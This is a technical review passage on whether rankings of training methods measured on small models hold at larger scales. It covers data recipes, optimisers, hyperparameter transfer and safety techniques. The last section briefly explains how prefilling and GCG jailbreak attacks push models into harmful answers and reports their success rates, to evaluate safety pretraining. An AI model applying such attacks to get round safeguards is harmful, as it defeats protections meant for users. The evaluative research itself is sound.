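Measurements at one scale give no information about D. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. Measuring the small model's losses more precisely gives a better estimate of one option's advantage at that scale, but not of how the advantage will change with scale. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 gave the lower loss in a model with 80 million, by 0.139 nats (a unit based on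 the natural logarithm). The advantage therefore changed by more than 0.139 nats, although the second model was only 2.3 times larger.

Results at two scales show how much the lead changed between them, but not how much it will change at the next. If A's lead falls from 10 points to 6 when the model becomes eight times larger, it might fall to 2 after another eightfold increase, stay at 6, or reverse.

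### External validity

König and colleagues describe the same problem in terms borrowed from the social sciences. They call a change to a training recipe a treatment, and define its effect as the difference it makes to the average outcome. An experiment on proxy models can measure this effect well, since researchers can repeat it and change one thing at a time. Its main weakness is external validity, because the effect measured on the proxy may not hold for the target recipe.

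König and colleagues conclude that proxy experiments alone cannot establish external validity across scale, and that researchers have to check it with experiments on larger models. A claim that a scaling law exists is usually also a claim of external validity, so it needs the same support. Theory and the track record of similar predictions can provide some of that support. A track record is more useful for pretraining loss, which tends to change smoothly with scale, than for abilities that appear only above a certain model size. No proxy below that size can show which method is better at producing the ability.

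The two recipes may also differ in more than scale. König and colleagues cite cases where scaling laws held only while the composition of the pretraining data stayed the same, and one where data choices made using proxies stopped being valid once other training settings changed. If developers change the data or the optimiser when they build the large model, D also has to cover the effect of those changes.

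Testing the target model itself can still mislead if researchers replace the treatment with a cheaper one, because the experiment then measures the effect of a different procedure. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private text for several rounds because they cannot afford to include the text in pretraining. According to König and colleagues, this tends to overestimate how easily attackers could recover text that appeared only once in pretraining.

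### Constant effects and settled rankings

The strongest assumption is that the effect is the same at both scales, so D is zero. König and colleagues state this formally as the condition for a proxy recipe to be externally valid. Selection does not require an assumption this strong, because a lead can shrink from 6 points to 1 without changing which candidate is better.

Whether an effect is constant also depends on how the analyst measures it. Suppose the attack success rate on the proxy is 14% for A and 20% for B. If B's rate on the target is only 3%, A cannot still lead by 6 points, because its rate cannot be negative. It could still have 30% fewer successful attacks than B, which would give it a rate of 2.1% and a lead of 0.9 points. The analyst therefore has to choose between assuming a constant difference and assuming a constant ratio.

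A weaker assumption is that the ranking stops changing at some size below that of the proxy. This resembles the lower limit l_n in the theory of cross-validation, except that the ranking must now hold far above the largest tested scale. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) proves a result of this kind for choosing between two training data sets. It studies random feature models, a simple kind of network whose training is easy to analyse mathematically. If the network is wider than a certain threshold and the learning rate is small enough, then with high probability the two data sets rank in the same order as they would at infinite width. Two networks above the threshold should therefore usually give the same ranking.

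This seems to be the closest existing result to a consistency theorem over model scale. No general theorem appears to give conditions under which a choice among arbitrary training methods becomes reliable as the proxy model grows. Even in the random feature case, an analyst would have to know that the proxy was above the threshold, and the theorem does not apply directly to large language models.

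*Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility* (2026) uses another assumption to justify scoring training examples with a small model. It assumes that the large model's gradients, which determine how each example changes the parameters, are approximately a rescaled and rotated copy of the small model's. Two examples then keep their order if the rescaled difference between their scores exceeds the error in this approximation. This condition has the same form as the transfer bound, with the approximation error in place of D. That error cannot be measured from the small model alone.

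### Scaling curves

Instead of limiting the change in the lead, an analyst can assume a formula for each candidate's loss and extend the fitted curve. A common choice for language models is

loss = floor + a / (parameters)^b + c / (training data)^d,

where a, b, c and d are constants to estimate, and d is no longer the lead. The formula excludes most of the possible worlds, but the fit may still leave the ranking at the target uncertain.

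Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Small-Scale Experiments* when they compared two designs of the transformer, the network behind most language models. The designs differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a suitable size. The original design, post-norm, places them after each processing step, and the later pre-norm design places them before it. The researchers trained models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, trying between 128 and 512 combinations of settings for each design and size. They fitted scaling curves to the results and checked the curves on models with 134 million parameters.

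They fitted the curves once with a separate floor for each design and once with a shared floor. Both versions predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, although those models were four times larger than the ones used for fitting. Pre-norm did better over the tested range. For much larger models, the version with separate floors predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, while the version with a shared floor predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. This is a real case in which small-scale results could not distinguish between two possible outcomes at a larger scale.

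Far beyond the data, a comparison of scaling curves depends mainly on their estimated floors, and Lourie and colleagues found that these estimates varied widely from one sample of training runs to another. They therefore advise against choosing a method only because it has the lowest extrapolated loss. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and scaled better near the data, where the curves were most reliable. These reasons are sensible, but they do not prove that pre-norm would perform better at every larger scale.

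Poor tuning of the small models can make the scaling curves misleading. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling curve, while 256 gave an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A method can therefore lose on a small model because nobody found good settings for it, and this disadvantage may shrink on a larger model even if the methods scale equally well.

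### Settings that transfer under a scaling rule

Developers also use small models to choose settings for large ones, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best learning rate usually changes with the model's width, the number of units in each layer. A scaling rule is meant to correct for this by setting the learning rate to ν · n^(−γ), where n is the width and γ is a fixed exponent. The developer tunes ν on a narrow model and uses the same ν on a wide one. The best-known such rule is the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

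Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, ask when this saves computation. They assume that the best ν approaches a limit as the width grows, and that moving away from the best value makes the loss noticeably worse. They then define three quantities:

- a_n, the gap between the best possible loss at width n and the best possible loss at infinite width
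- b_n, the distance between the best ν at width n and the best ν at infinite width
- c_n, the extra loss of an infinitely wide model that uses the ν tuned at width n.

The last of these, c_n, is the regret from transfer. Suppose that, for every value of ν, the loss at width n is within a_n of the loss at infinite width. Choosing ν at width n then gives a regret of at most 2a_n, because the losses of the chosen value and the best value can each be off by up to a_n. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if c_n shrinks faster than a_n, meaning that c_n / a_n tends to zero. The regret from using the narrow model's setting then becomes negligible compared with the loss due to the narrow model's limited width.

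Near the best setting, the loss curve is shaped like a bowl, so c_n is proportional to the square of b_n. If a_n shrinks like n^(−α) and b_n like n^(−β), then transfer is fast exactly when β is greater than α/2. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the computing budget grows, the same condition determines whether tuning a narrow model and then training a wide one is better than spending the whole budget on tuning at one width. Suppose there is one setting to tune, a_n and b_n both shrink like 1/n, and the computation for a training run grows like n². With 100 times as much computation, transfer reduces the remaining loss gap by a factor of 10, compared with about 6 for direct tuning.

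Transfer is provably fast for a penalty on large weights in a random feature model. Making the model ten times wider divides the loss gap by about 10 and the bound on the regret by 100. Transfer was slow when a two-layer network had to learn whether points lay inside a ball. The best learning rate approached a limit so slowly that the regret shrank at about the same rate as the loss gap. In another two-layer network, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the earlier value was clearly worse for wider networks. A developer who had tested only narrower networks would have carried over the wrong learning rate.

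The optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, also affected how well a tuned learning rate carried over to larger models. Ghosh and colleagues trained small language models with widths from 128 to 2,048. With the Adam optimiser, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was almost perfect at every larger width. With the newer Muon optimiser, it was noticeably worse than the best learning rate at large widths. They suggest that with Adam, most of the fall in loss comes from a few directions of change that are nearly the same at every width and largely determine the best learning rate. Extra width improves the rest of the loss but hardly affects which learning rate is best. They regard their evidence for this as qualitative.

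Fast transfer guarantees small regret across model scale, but only for settings like the learning rate, where nearby values give nearly the same loss. Two methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests have no continuous path between them. The wrong one might do slightly better on the narrow model, and choosing it could still lead to large regret on the wide model. The condition also describes a limit at infinite width, which nobody can train, so developers have to estimate the rates from finite models.

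### Testing at successively larger scales

When no assumption justifies a single large jump, an analyst can increase the scale in stages and drop weak candidates along the way. Successive halving is a simple way to do this. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed it for choosing among settings while training is still in progress. With eight candidates and a total budget of 2,400 units of training, it works as follows:

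1. Divide the budget equally among three rounds, which gives 800 units to each.
2. Train all eight candidates for 100 units each, and keep the best four.
3. Train those four for another 200 units each, and keep the best two.
4. Train those two for another 400 units each, and keep the better one.

In one experiment with 100 combinations of settings for a classifier, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than giving every combination the same amount of training.

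The candidate that would eventually win may start badly and be dropped early. Suppose that seven of the eight candidates follow A's curve from the two-curve example and the eighth follows B's, with n now counting units of training. After 100 units, the eighth has an error of 0.20 and the others have 0.07, so the analyst drops it in the first round. By 700 units, it would have had an error of 0.029 and the others 0.053, so it would have won the final round.

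Jamieson and Talwalkar prevent this with a condition on the curves. If, from t units of training onward, each of two candidates has an error that differs from its final error by less than half the gap between the two final errors, their order at t must match their final order. A's error approaches 0.05 and B's approaches zero, so half the gap is 0.025. A's error comes within 0.025 of its final value after 80 units, and B's after 800. The condition therefore guarantees the right order beyond 800 units, although the curves cross at 360.

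For the eight candidates, the main theorem guarantees success with a budget above about 38,000 units, while about 8,700 would be enough to carry the first round past the crossing point. Calculating either figure requires knowing how fast the curves settle. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that, without this knowledge, no amount of training can prove that a candidate is the best or rule it out, because its error might still change later. Even then, their theorem guarantees that, with eight candidates, the chosen one's final error exceeds the best one's by at most six times the most that any candidate's error can still change after the first round.

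These results concern the amount of training, not model size. A candidate that survives a round can resume training, but a larger model normally has to start from scratch. If the training data grow in proportion to the parameters, doubling the parameters quadruples the compute for a run, so halving the number of candidates would still double the compute for each round. To keep compute constant, an analyst could test 64 candidates at 125 million parameters, 16 at 250 million, 4 at 500 million and one at a billion. But keeping only a quarter of the candidates after each round would make it easier to lose one that leads only at larger sizes. A safer rule, suggested by the transfer bound, is to keep every candidate within D + e of the leader, where D now covers only the step to the next size.

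### Candidates with diminishing returns

An analyst who knows something about the shape of the curves can put a limit on how much a late starter might still improve. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, study a problem in which an analyst has T units of training ("pulls") to divide among several candidates ("arms"). The best candidate is the one that would perform best after receiving all T units, so it may change with T. With 1,000 units divided equally among five candidates, the analyst must judge which would be best at 1,000 after giving each only 200.

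Mussi and colleagues assume that performance never falls with more training and that each unit of training adds no more than the one before it. Future performance can then be no lower than current performance, and no higher than it would be if improvement continued at its current rate. This gives a limit on D that the analyst can estimate from the data.

The two-curve example satisfies both conditions if performance means accuracy (1 minus the error). Suppose the analyst knows each curve exactly up to the present and wants the best candidate at 1,000 units.

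| Units so far | Possible accuracy of A at 1,000 | Possible accuracy of B at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.943 to 0.959 | 0.933 to 1.000 |
| 500 | 0.946 to 0.950 | 0.960 to 1.000 |

At 300 units the ranges overlap, so the analyst should not drop B even though A is ahead. At 500 units the analyst can be certain that B will be better at 1,000. This certainty begins at about 416 units, soon after the curves cross, but would begin at about 2,200 if the target were 100,000 units. Diminishing returns can therefore show that a candidate already in the lead will stay there, but in this example they cannot show in advance that B will overtake A.

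With noisy results, the analyst has to estimate these limits. Of the two algorithms by Mussi and colleagues, R-UCBE always trains the candidate with the highest plausible future performance, which gives candidates that improve late more chances. R-SR trains the candidates in phases and drops the one with the worst recent average after each phase. Both have guarantees once the budget is large enough.

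Every algorithm needs a minimum budget. Below that minimum, it does no better than guessing on some sets of curves, even without noise. With 65 candidates, the best of which leads every rival by 0.01 at the target, the minimum is 800 units if the improvement from each unit may shrink as slowly as n^(−2), the rate for A and B. It rises to 10,000 units if the improvement may shrink as slowly as n^(−1.5), because a candidate that is behind can then keep catching up for much longer.

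Mussi and colleagues tested the algorithms on five simulated candidates, where the best candidate changed at a budget of 185 units. Below that budget, every algorithm chose the wrong candidate more than 20% of the time. R-UCBE became reliable soon after 185 units, while R-SR needed more than 1,000 to bring its error rate below 5%. But R-UCBE used much of its budget on the wrong candidates, so its final choice had received less training and performed worse than R-SR's.

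Applying this approach to model scale would require assuming that each increase in model size helps less than the one before. An ability that appears only above a certain size breaks this assumption. For example, a safety method might have no effect on small models because they cannot follow its instructions, but work well on larger ones. Its measured performance would be flat across the small models, so a straight-line extension would predict no improvement, and the analyst might drop the method before testing it on models large enough for it to work.

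## How well small-scale rankings hold in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It is the best-measured case of choosing a method on a small model and using it on a large one. For several sets of candidates, researchers have trained every candidate at both sizes and counted how often the small-model ranking matched the large-model ranking. In most of these studies the large model has about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

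### Twenty-five recipes for training data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 data recipes, each a choice of text sources and rules for removing duplicates and low-quality pages. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter. They scored each model by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, and took the average of three full runs at 1 billion parameters as the recipe's true score.

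Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs, and guessing would put about half of them in the right order. Ranking the recipes by their scores at 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, a measure called decision accuracy, using roughly 2% of the compute of a target run. Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on the proxy.

The compute needed to rank the recipes varied greatly between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, proxies ranked them well with 100,000 times less compute than the target. Rankings on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, were not useful until compute passed a threshold. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, proxies smaller than a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model ranked the recipes no better than chance.

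Some of this difficulty comes from the scoring. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem, yet give the correct solution a slightly higher probability after training on better data. When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models by that probability, decision accuracy on two programming tests rose from near chance to about 80%. This scoring did not help on two maths tests.

DataDecide also fitted scaling curves in eight ways and ranked the recipes by their predicted scores at 1 billion parameters. None of the eight gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking at a single small size. A fitted curve can in principle predict that two recipes will swap ranks at a larger size, but it requires several training runs per recipe, and errors in those runs carry over into the prediction. The eight methods were simple baselines, so a better method may still exist.

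### What 80% implies about crossings

Even a precise ranking at 150 million parameters will put two recipes in the wrong order for 1 billion if one overtakes the other in between. Such crossings limit decision accuracy, and Magnusson and colleagues infer from the high accuracy they measured that there were relatively few.

A simple calculation shows how few. Let x be the share of pairs whose true order reverses between the two sizes, and suppose that noise puts any pair in the wrong order with probability m. Then

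decision accuracy = (1 − x)(1 − m) + x · m.

| Pairs misordered by noise (m) | Share of true reversals (x) if decision accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 0% |

On these assumptions, at most a fifth of the pairs reversed, and possibly none did. Magnusson and colleagues report that the trends they measured "cross over frequently", and that true crossings are hard to distinguish from noise. Frequent crossings are compatible with few lasting reversals, because two recipes with nearly equal scores can change places several times and finish in their original order.

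Noise affects the target ranking too. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs on a single test was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes. An average of three such runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the order of two recipes a point apart remains uncertain even after three full training runs of each.

Decision accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, while a developer mainly wants the best recipe. Suppose a proxy put the best of 25 recipes last but ranked the other 24 correctly. It would order 276 of the 300 pairs correctly, a decision accuracy of 92%, but the developer would choose the second-best recipe. Whether that mattered would depend on the regret, which decision accuracy does not measure.

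### Close scores and noisy benchmarks

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for properties of a benchmark that make small-scale rankings reliable. They used the DataDecide models with 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion, and calculated two quantities for each benchmark:

- signal, the difference between the highest and lowest scores of the 25 models, divided by their mean
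- noise, the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved near the end of training), divided by its mean.

Neither the spread between recipes' scores nor the noise between checkpoints predicted decision accuracy well alone, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79, which accounts for about 63% of the variation. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, the harder version of ARC Easy, ranged over 1.7 points. Two recipes a point apart could therefore swap ranks depending on which checkpoint the researcher tested. HellaSwag scores were much steadier, but the recipes were so close together that even a little noise could change their order.

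Averaging the scores of several checkpoints made rankings more reliable, as did dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, in some cases even when fewer than half the questions remained. Both techniques reduce reversals caused by noise, but not those that occur because a different method is better at larger scale.

Some studies report Kendall's tau instead of decision accuracy. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

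tau = 2 × decision accuracy − 1.

A decision accuracy of 80% is therefore the same result as a tau of 0.6, and guessing gives a tau of about zero.

Small models are especially poor predictors of larger models' reasoning performance. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, was noisy and trended in the wrong direction, while larger models improved steadily. They replaced accuracy with a measure of how well the small model predicts a worked solution written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was more confident about. With this measure, proxies below 100 million parameters ranked the 25 recipes with a decision accuracy of 80.8% and needed at least 100 times less compute than the best alternative measure.

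That figure comes from ARC Challenge and a test of common sense, because MATH500 was too noisy to rank recipes even with a target model of 1.2 billion parameters. Koh and colleagues tested harder reasoning with target models of 13 billion and 32 billion parameters, but they varied the amount of training text, not the recipe. So there is still little evidence that small models can be used to choose between recipes for advanced reasoning.

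### How small the proxy can be

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small proxy models and a 760-million-parameter target model on each of ten data sets. For each of six test sets, they calculated how strongly the proxies' losses correlated with the target's across the ten training sets.

| Proxy parameters | Parameters in target ÷ proxy | Compute for target ÷ proxy | Correlation of losses |
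|---|---|---|---|
| 57 million | 13 | 175 | Generally high |
| 40 million | 19 | 370 | High on four test sets, weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA |

The compute ratios are much larger than the parameter ratios because the smaller models also trained on less text. A proxy could be useful even when its accuracy was poor. On HellaSwag, for example, some proxies answered no better than chance, but their losses closely tracked the target's.

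A high correlation can hide mistakes in ranking similar data sets, since a few very good or very bad ones may account for most of it. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to choose training examples for the 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy they tried did better than random selection, but the benefit began to fall when the proxy's compute was reduced to a quarter of the target's. Choosing individual examples may therefore require a larger proxy than ranking whole data sets.

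### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

Training every small model with the same settings, as researchers usually do to keep comparisons fair, can favour the wrong data set. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports an experiment comparing DCLM, a large collection of web text, with a version that had more of its repeated text removed. A model with 125 million parameters did better on DCLM at one common learning rate and better on the other version at a slightly higher one. Developers normally tune the large model for whichever data set they choose, so a ranking at one fixed learning rate may not show which data set is better after tuning.

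The explanation starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on validation text by approximately

−η · a + η² · b / 2,

where a measures how well the training text pushes the model in the direction that helps on the validation text, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss works against a large step. Suppose one data set has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2. The first reduces the loss more when η is below 0.1, and the second when η is above 0.1.

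The proposed remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term determines the ranking. The random-feature theorem from the previous section supports this for a much simpler model. The researchers tested the remedy on 23 recipes, with proxies from three families of language models and larger targets tuned separately for each recipe. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 (1 means identical order). At learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three families.

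They also measured regret, the gap in validation loss between the best recipe and the one a developer would choose by training the target on each of the proxy's top few recipes and keeping the best. Regret could exceed 0.25 when the proxies used standard learning rates, but it was much closer to zero when they used very low ones.

A model trained this way learns little, and its loss mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. The ranking is therefore reliable only if the validation text is well chosen. The tests also stopped at 1 billion parameters and used each piece of text only once, so they do not cover recipes that repeat data.

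These results may also qualify the 80% figure from DataDecide, which used one rule to set the learning rate for every recipe at a given size. If that rule favored the same recipes at both sizes, the small-scale and large-scale rankings would agree partly because of this shared bias. Agreement could be lower if the learning rate of the large models were tuned separately for each recipe.

### Optimisers whose lead may shrink

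Unequal tuning has caused similar confusion in comparisons of optimisers. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, adjusts each parameter separately, whereas newer optimisers such as Muon and Soap use the matrix structure of the network's parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared 11 optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They expressed each result as a speed-up, the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss divided by the amount the other optimiser used.

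Earlier papers had claimed that newer optimizers could train models about twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could produce a twofold speed-up, so many of those comparisons had used a weak baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speed-ups were about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Muon kept its lead in loss over that range, but at the largest size it no longer did better on benchmarks (an average of 66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW). From curves fitted to 16 runs, the researchers predicted that AdamW would be slightly ahead at 7 billion parameters, but they did not test this.

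The ranking of optimisers changed with the amount of training text. Muon was the best up to four times the standard amount, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. At eight times the standard amount, Soap and Kron both outperformed it.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline with model size. They adjusted the learning rate by μP, the rule discussed in the previous section, and reduced weight decay (which pulls the parameters towards zero) in proportion to width. Muon's speed-up then stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly vanished with incorrect scaling.

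Speed-ups are very sensitive to such choices because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By the same rule, a speed-up of 1.4 means a loss about 1.7% lower, and a speed-up of 1.1 means about 0.5% lower. Slightly poor settings for Muon on the larger models could therefore account for the whole decline. Wen and colleagues predicted their settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models, and the only full search they describe to check those predictions was for AdamW. The two studies also used different data and training lengths, so it is not settled whether Muon's advantage really shrinks.

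Better tuning can also reveal a lead that grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon that changes the weight decay during training. After both versions were tuned equally well, only about 10% of the variant's apparent advantage remained at the smallest size, but that share rose to 13% and then 21% as the models grew. The same paper reports that Microsoft used Muon in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. This is some evidence that Muon works far above 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that AdamW would have done worse.

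The ranking can also depend on whether methods are compared at equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW won on language with equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of its training time. Those experiments used small models on a single processor, and Wen and colleagues cite work in which a better implementation cut the overhead to less than 10%.

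### A reversal after fine-tuning

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found a clearer reversal by studying what happens after pretraining, in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. The model then improves on the new task but forgets some of what it learned earlier. Li and colleagues measured both effects in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters.

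Muon always gave lower pretraining loss than AdamW. With enough pretraining text, however, the AdamW models learned a new task in fine-tuning as well or better, and forgot less. When the task was a set of maths questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest. A developer who compared the two optimisers on 30-million-parameter models at the standard 20 tokens per parameter would therefore choose Muon, even though AdamW would already be better for this purpose at 600 million parameters and the same ratio. The total amount of text at which AdamW overtook Muon changed much less, from about 9.6 billion tokens to 6 billion.

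The crossing point depended on the fine-tuning data, but the trend held across four data sets. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the reversal also appeared when the researchers chose the pretraining settings that gave the best results after fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They measured the gap between the right token's score and the average wrong token's score, divided by the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. A larger ratio should make right answers harder to disturb. Muon's ratio was larger than AdamW's with little pretraining text but smaller with a lot. A proof for a very simple memory model shows a similar trend, but it covers only one training step and replaces AdamW with plain gradient descent.

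### How much full tuning can repair

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small models. They argue that regular scaling appears from 4 million parameters upward, and that others missed it because they didn't do the extensive tuning described in the previous section. Curves fitted to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters predicted losses well for models with up to 268 million. Other details of method mattered less than tuning. Different ways of counting parameters made little difference, for example, although lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98%.

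Thorough tuning takes relatively little compute at these sizes. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million. This supports the warnings about learning rates and weak baselines, and suggests that some reported failures of small proxies were caused by poor tuning.

The claim covers changes to the model, with the training data held fixed. Lourie and colleagues argue that models with the same pretraining loss then have the same abilities, so the loss is enough to compare them. This doesn't hold when the training data differ. Scores on individual tasks are no substitute, because in earlier work the researchers cite, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They conclude that small experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale results when the data change, a more cautious view of data selection than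 the 80% from DataDecide might suggest.

Even with fixed data, the crossing between Muon and AdamW limits how far developers can trust pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues checked their rule on pretrained models, where it may well hold. But a developer who followed it would choose Muon at every size and data budget that Li and colleagues tested, including those where AdamW was better after fine-tuning. Tuning the small models more carefully would only have made the developer more certain of that choice.

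## Alignment techniques compared at several model sizes

The pretraining studies ranked lists of candidates at more than one model size. Many alignment studies instead apply a single technique to models of several sizes and compare each model with its untreated version.

### Changes of size, sign and order

The benefit of a safety technique is the untreated model's attack success rate minus the treated model's. As models grow, the benefit can increase, shrink or become negative, which means the technique does harm. The order of two techniques can also reverse. The figures in this table are made up, and each cell gives the attack success rates for no treatment, technique A and technique B.

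| What changes | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a benefit | 40%, 20%, 25% | 40%, 30%, 35% |
| Sign of a benefit | 40%, 20%, 25% | 20%, 15%, 24% |
| Order of A and B | 40%, 20%, 25% | 40%, 18%, 10% |

In the top row, A's benefit falls from 20 points to 10, but A still leads. In the middle row, B makes the large model less safe than no treatment would, so the ranking of B against no treatment reverses, but A leads B at both sizes. In the bottom row, both techniques help more on the large model, but B overtakes A. This is the only row where the ranking of the two techniques reverses. Researchers who test only one technique can detect a change in the size or sign of its effect, but not a change in how it ranks against other techniques.

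Whether a technique's benefit grows with model size can depend on whether the analyst measures it as a difference or a ratio. The order of two techniques on the same test does not depend on this choice, because the lower rate is lower by either measure.

### Early results on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. Bai and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects a model's other abilities. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026), a preprint that reviews such results, reports that RLHF lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. Someone who had tested only the small models would have concluded that safety training always reduces ability, an effect known as the alignment tax.

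Later work suggests that whether alignment training lowers or raises a model's ability depends on the training recipe as well as the model's size. Canale cites OpenAI's InstructGPT, where mixing some pretraining into the RLHF stage greatly reduced the alignment tax, and a study in which averaging the weights of models reduced it. In Canale's own experiments, the model that lost ability was the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters. It reached its safety targets without losing too much general knowledge in only one of six runs. Those experiments used a lighter kind of training than RLHF, so they do not show that the size at which the effect reverses has fallen from 10 billion parameters to below one billion.

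Ganguli and colleagues (2022) compared several safety interventions by asking people to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend. These trends alone do not establish that the ranking changed with size. Suppose attacks succeeded 10% of the time against a rival intervention at every size. If they succeeded 30%, 20% and 12% of the time against RLHF at three increasing sizes, RLHF would improve but remain worse than the rival throughout. If the RLHF rates were instead 15%, 9% and 5%, it would overtake the rival at the second size.

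Later tests do not show that larger models generally resist attacks better. The HarmBench comparison found no relation between size and resistance within model families ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The training procedure and data mattered more. In another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, larger models needed fewer examples before they produced harmful answers themselves.

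When a weak model supervises a strong one, both the supervisor's size and the student's size matter. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that weak supervisors draw out only part of a strong model's capability. Using a larger student with the same supervisor also widens the gap between the two models, so if a technique helps more with the larger student, the cause may be the gap rather than the student's size. Separating these effects requires varying both sizes.

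### Safety reflection in pretraining

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained competing techniques at four sizes. Their method teaches a model to check its own text for harmful content, and works as follows:

1. Split each pretraining document into segments of about 100 words.
2. Have a small classifier label each segment as safe or unsafe, and insert the label after the segment.
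3. Pretrain the model on the labelled text, so that it learns to produce the labels as well as the text.
4. Add labels in the same format to the examples used in post-training, the later stage in which the model learns to follow instructions.

The finished model stops writing when it labels its own text as unsafe. A competing method uses fewer resources by omitting the pretraining labels and teaching the model these checks only in post-training.

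The next table gives the share of harmful requests that a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered harmfully. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The GCG attack searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. AdvBench and DirectHarm4 are collections of harmful requests.

| Stages with safety labels | Prefilling | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
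|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Labels in pretraining alone gave no protection, and GCG succeeded far more often on AdvBench. Pretraining labels reduced the success of every attack when post-training also used labels. Whether they help or hurt therefore depends on later training, even at a fixed model size. The prefilling test used 330 requests, so the gap between 17.7% and 7.5% is about four standard errors. The standard error accounts for the choice of requests but not for variation between training runs.

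Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Using labels in both stages gave the lowest attack success rate at every size. In classifying text as safe or unsafe, the models that used labels only in post-training improved quickly with size and narrowed the gap, but were still behind at 4 billion parameters. Larger models can probably learn more from the limited range of examples in post-training.

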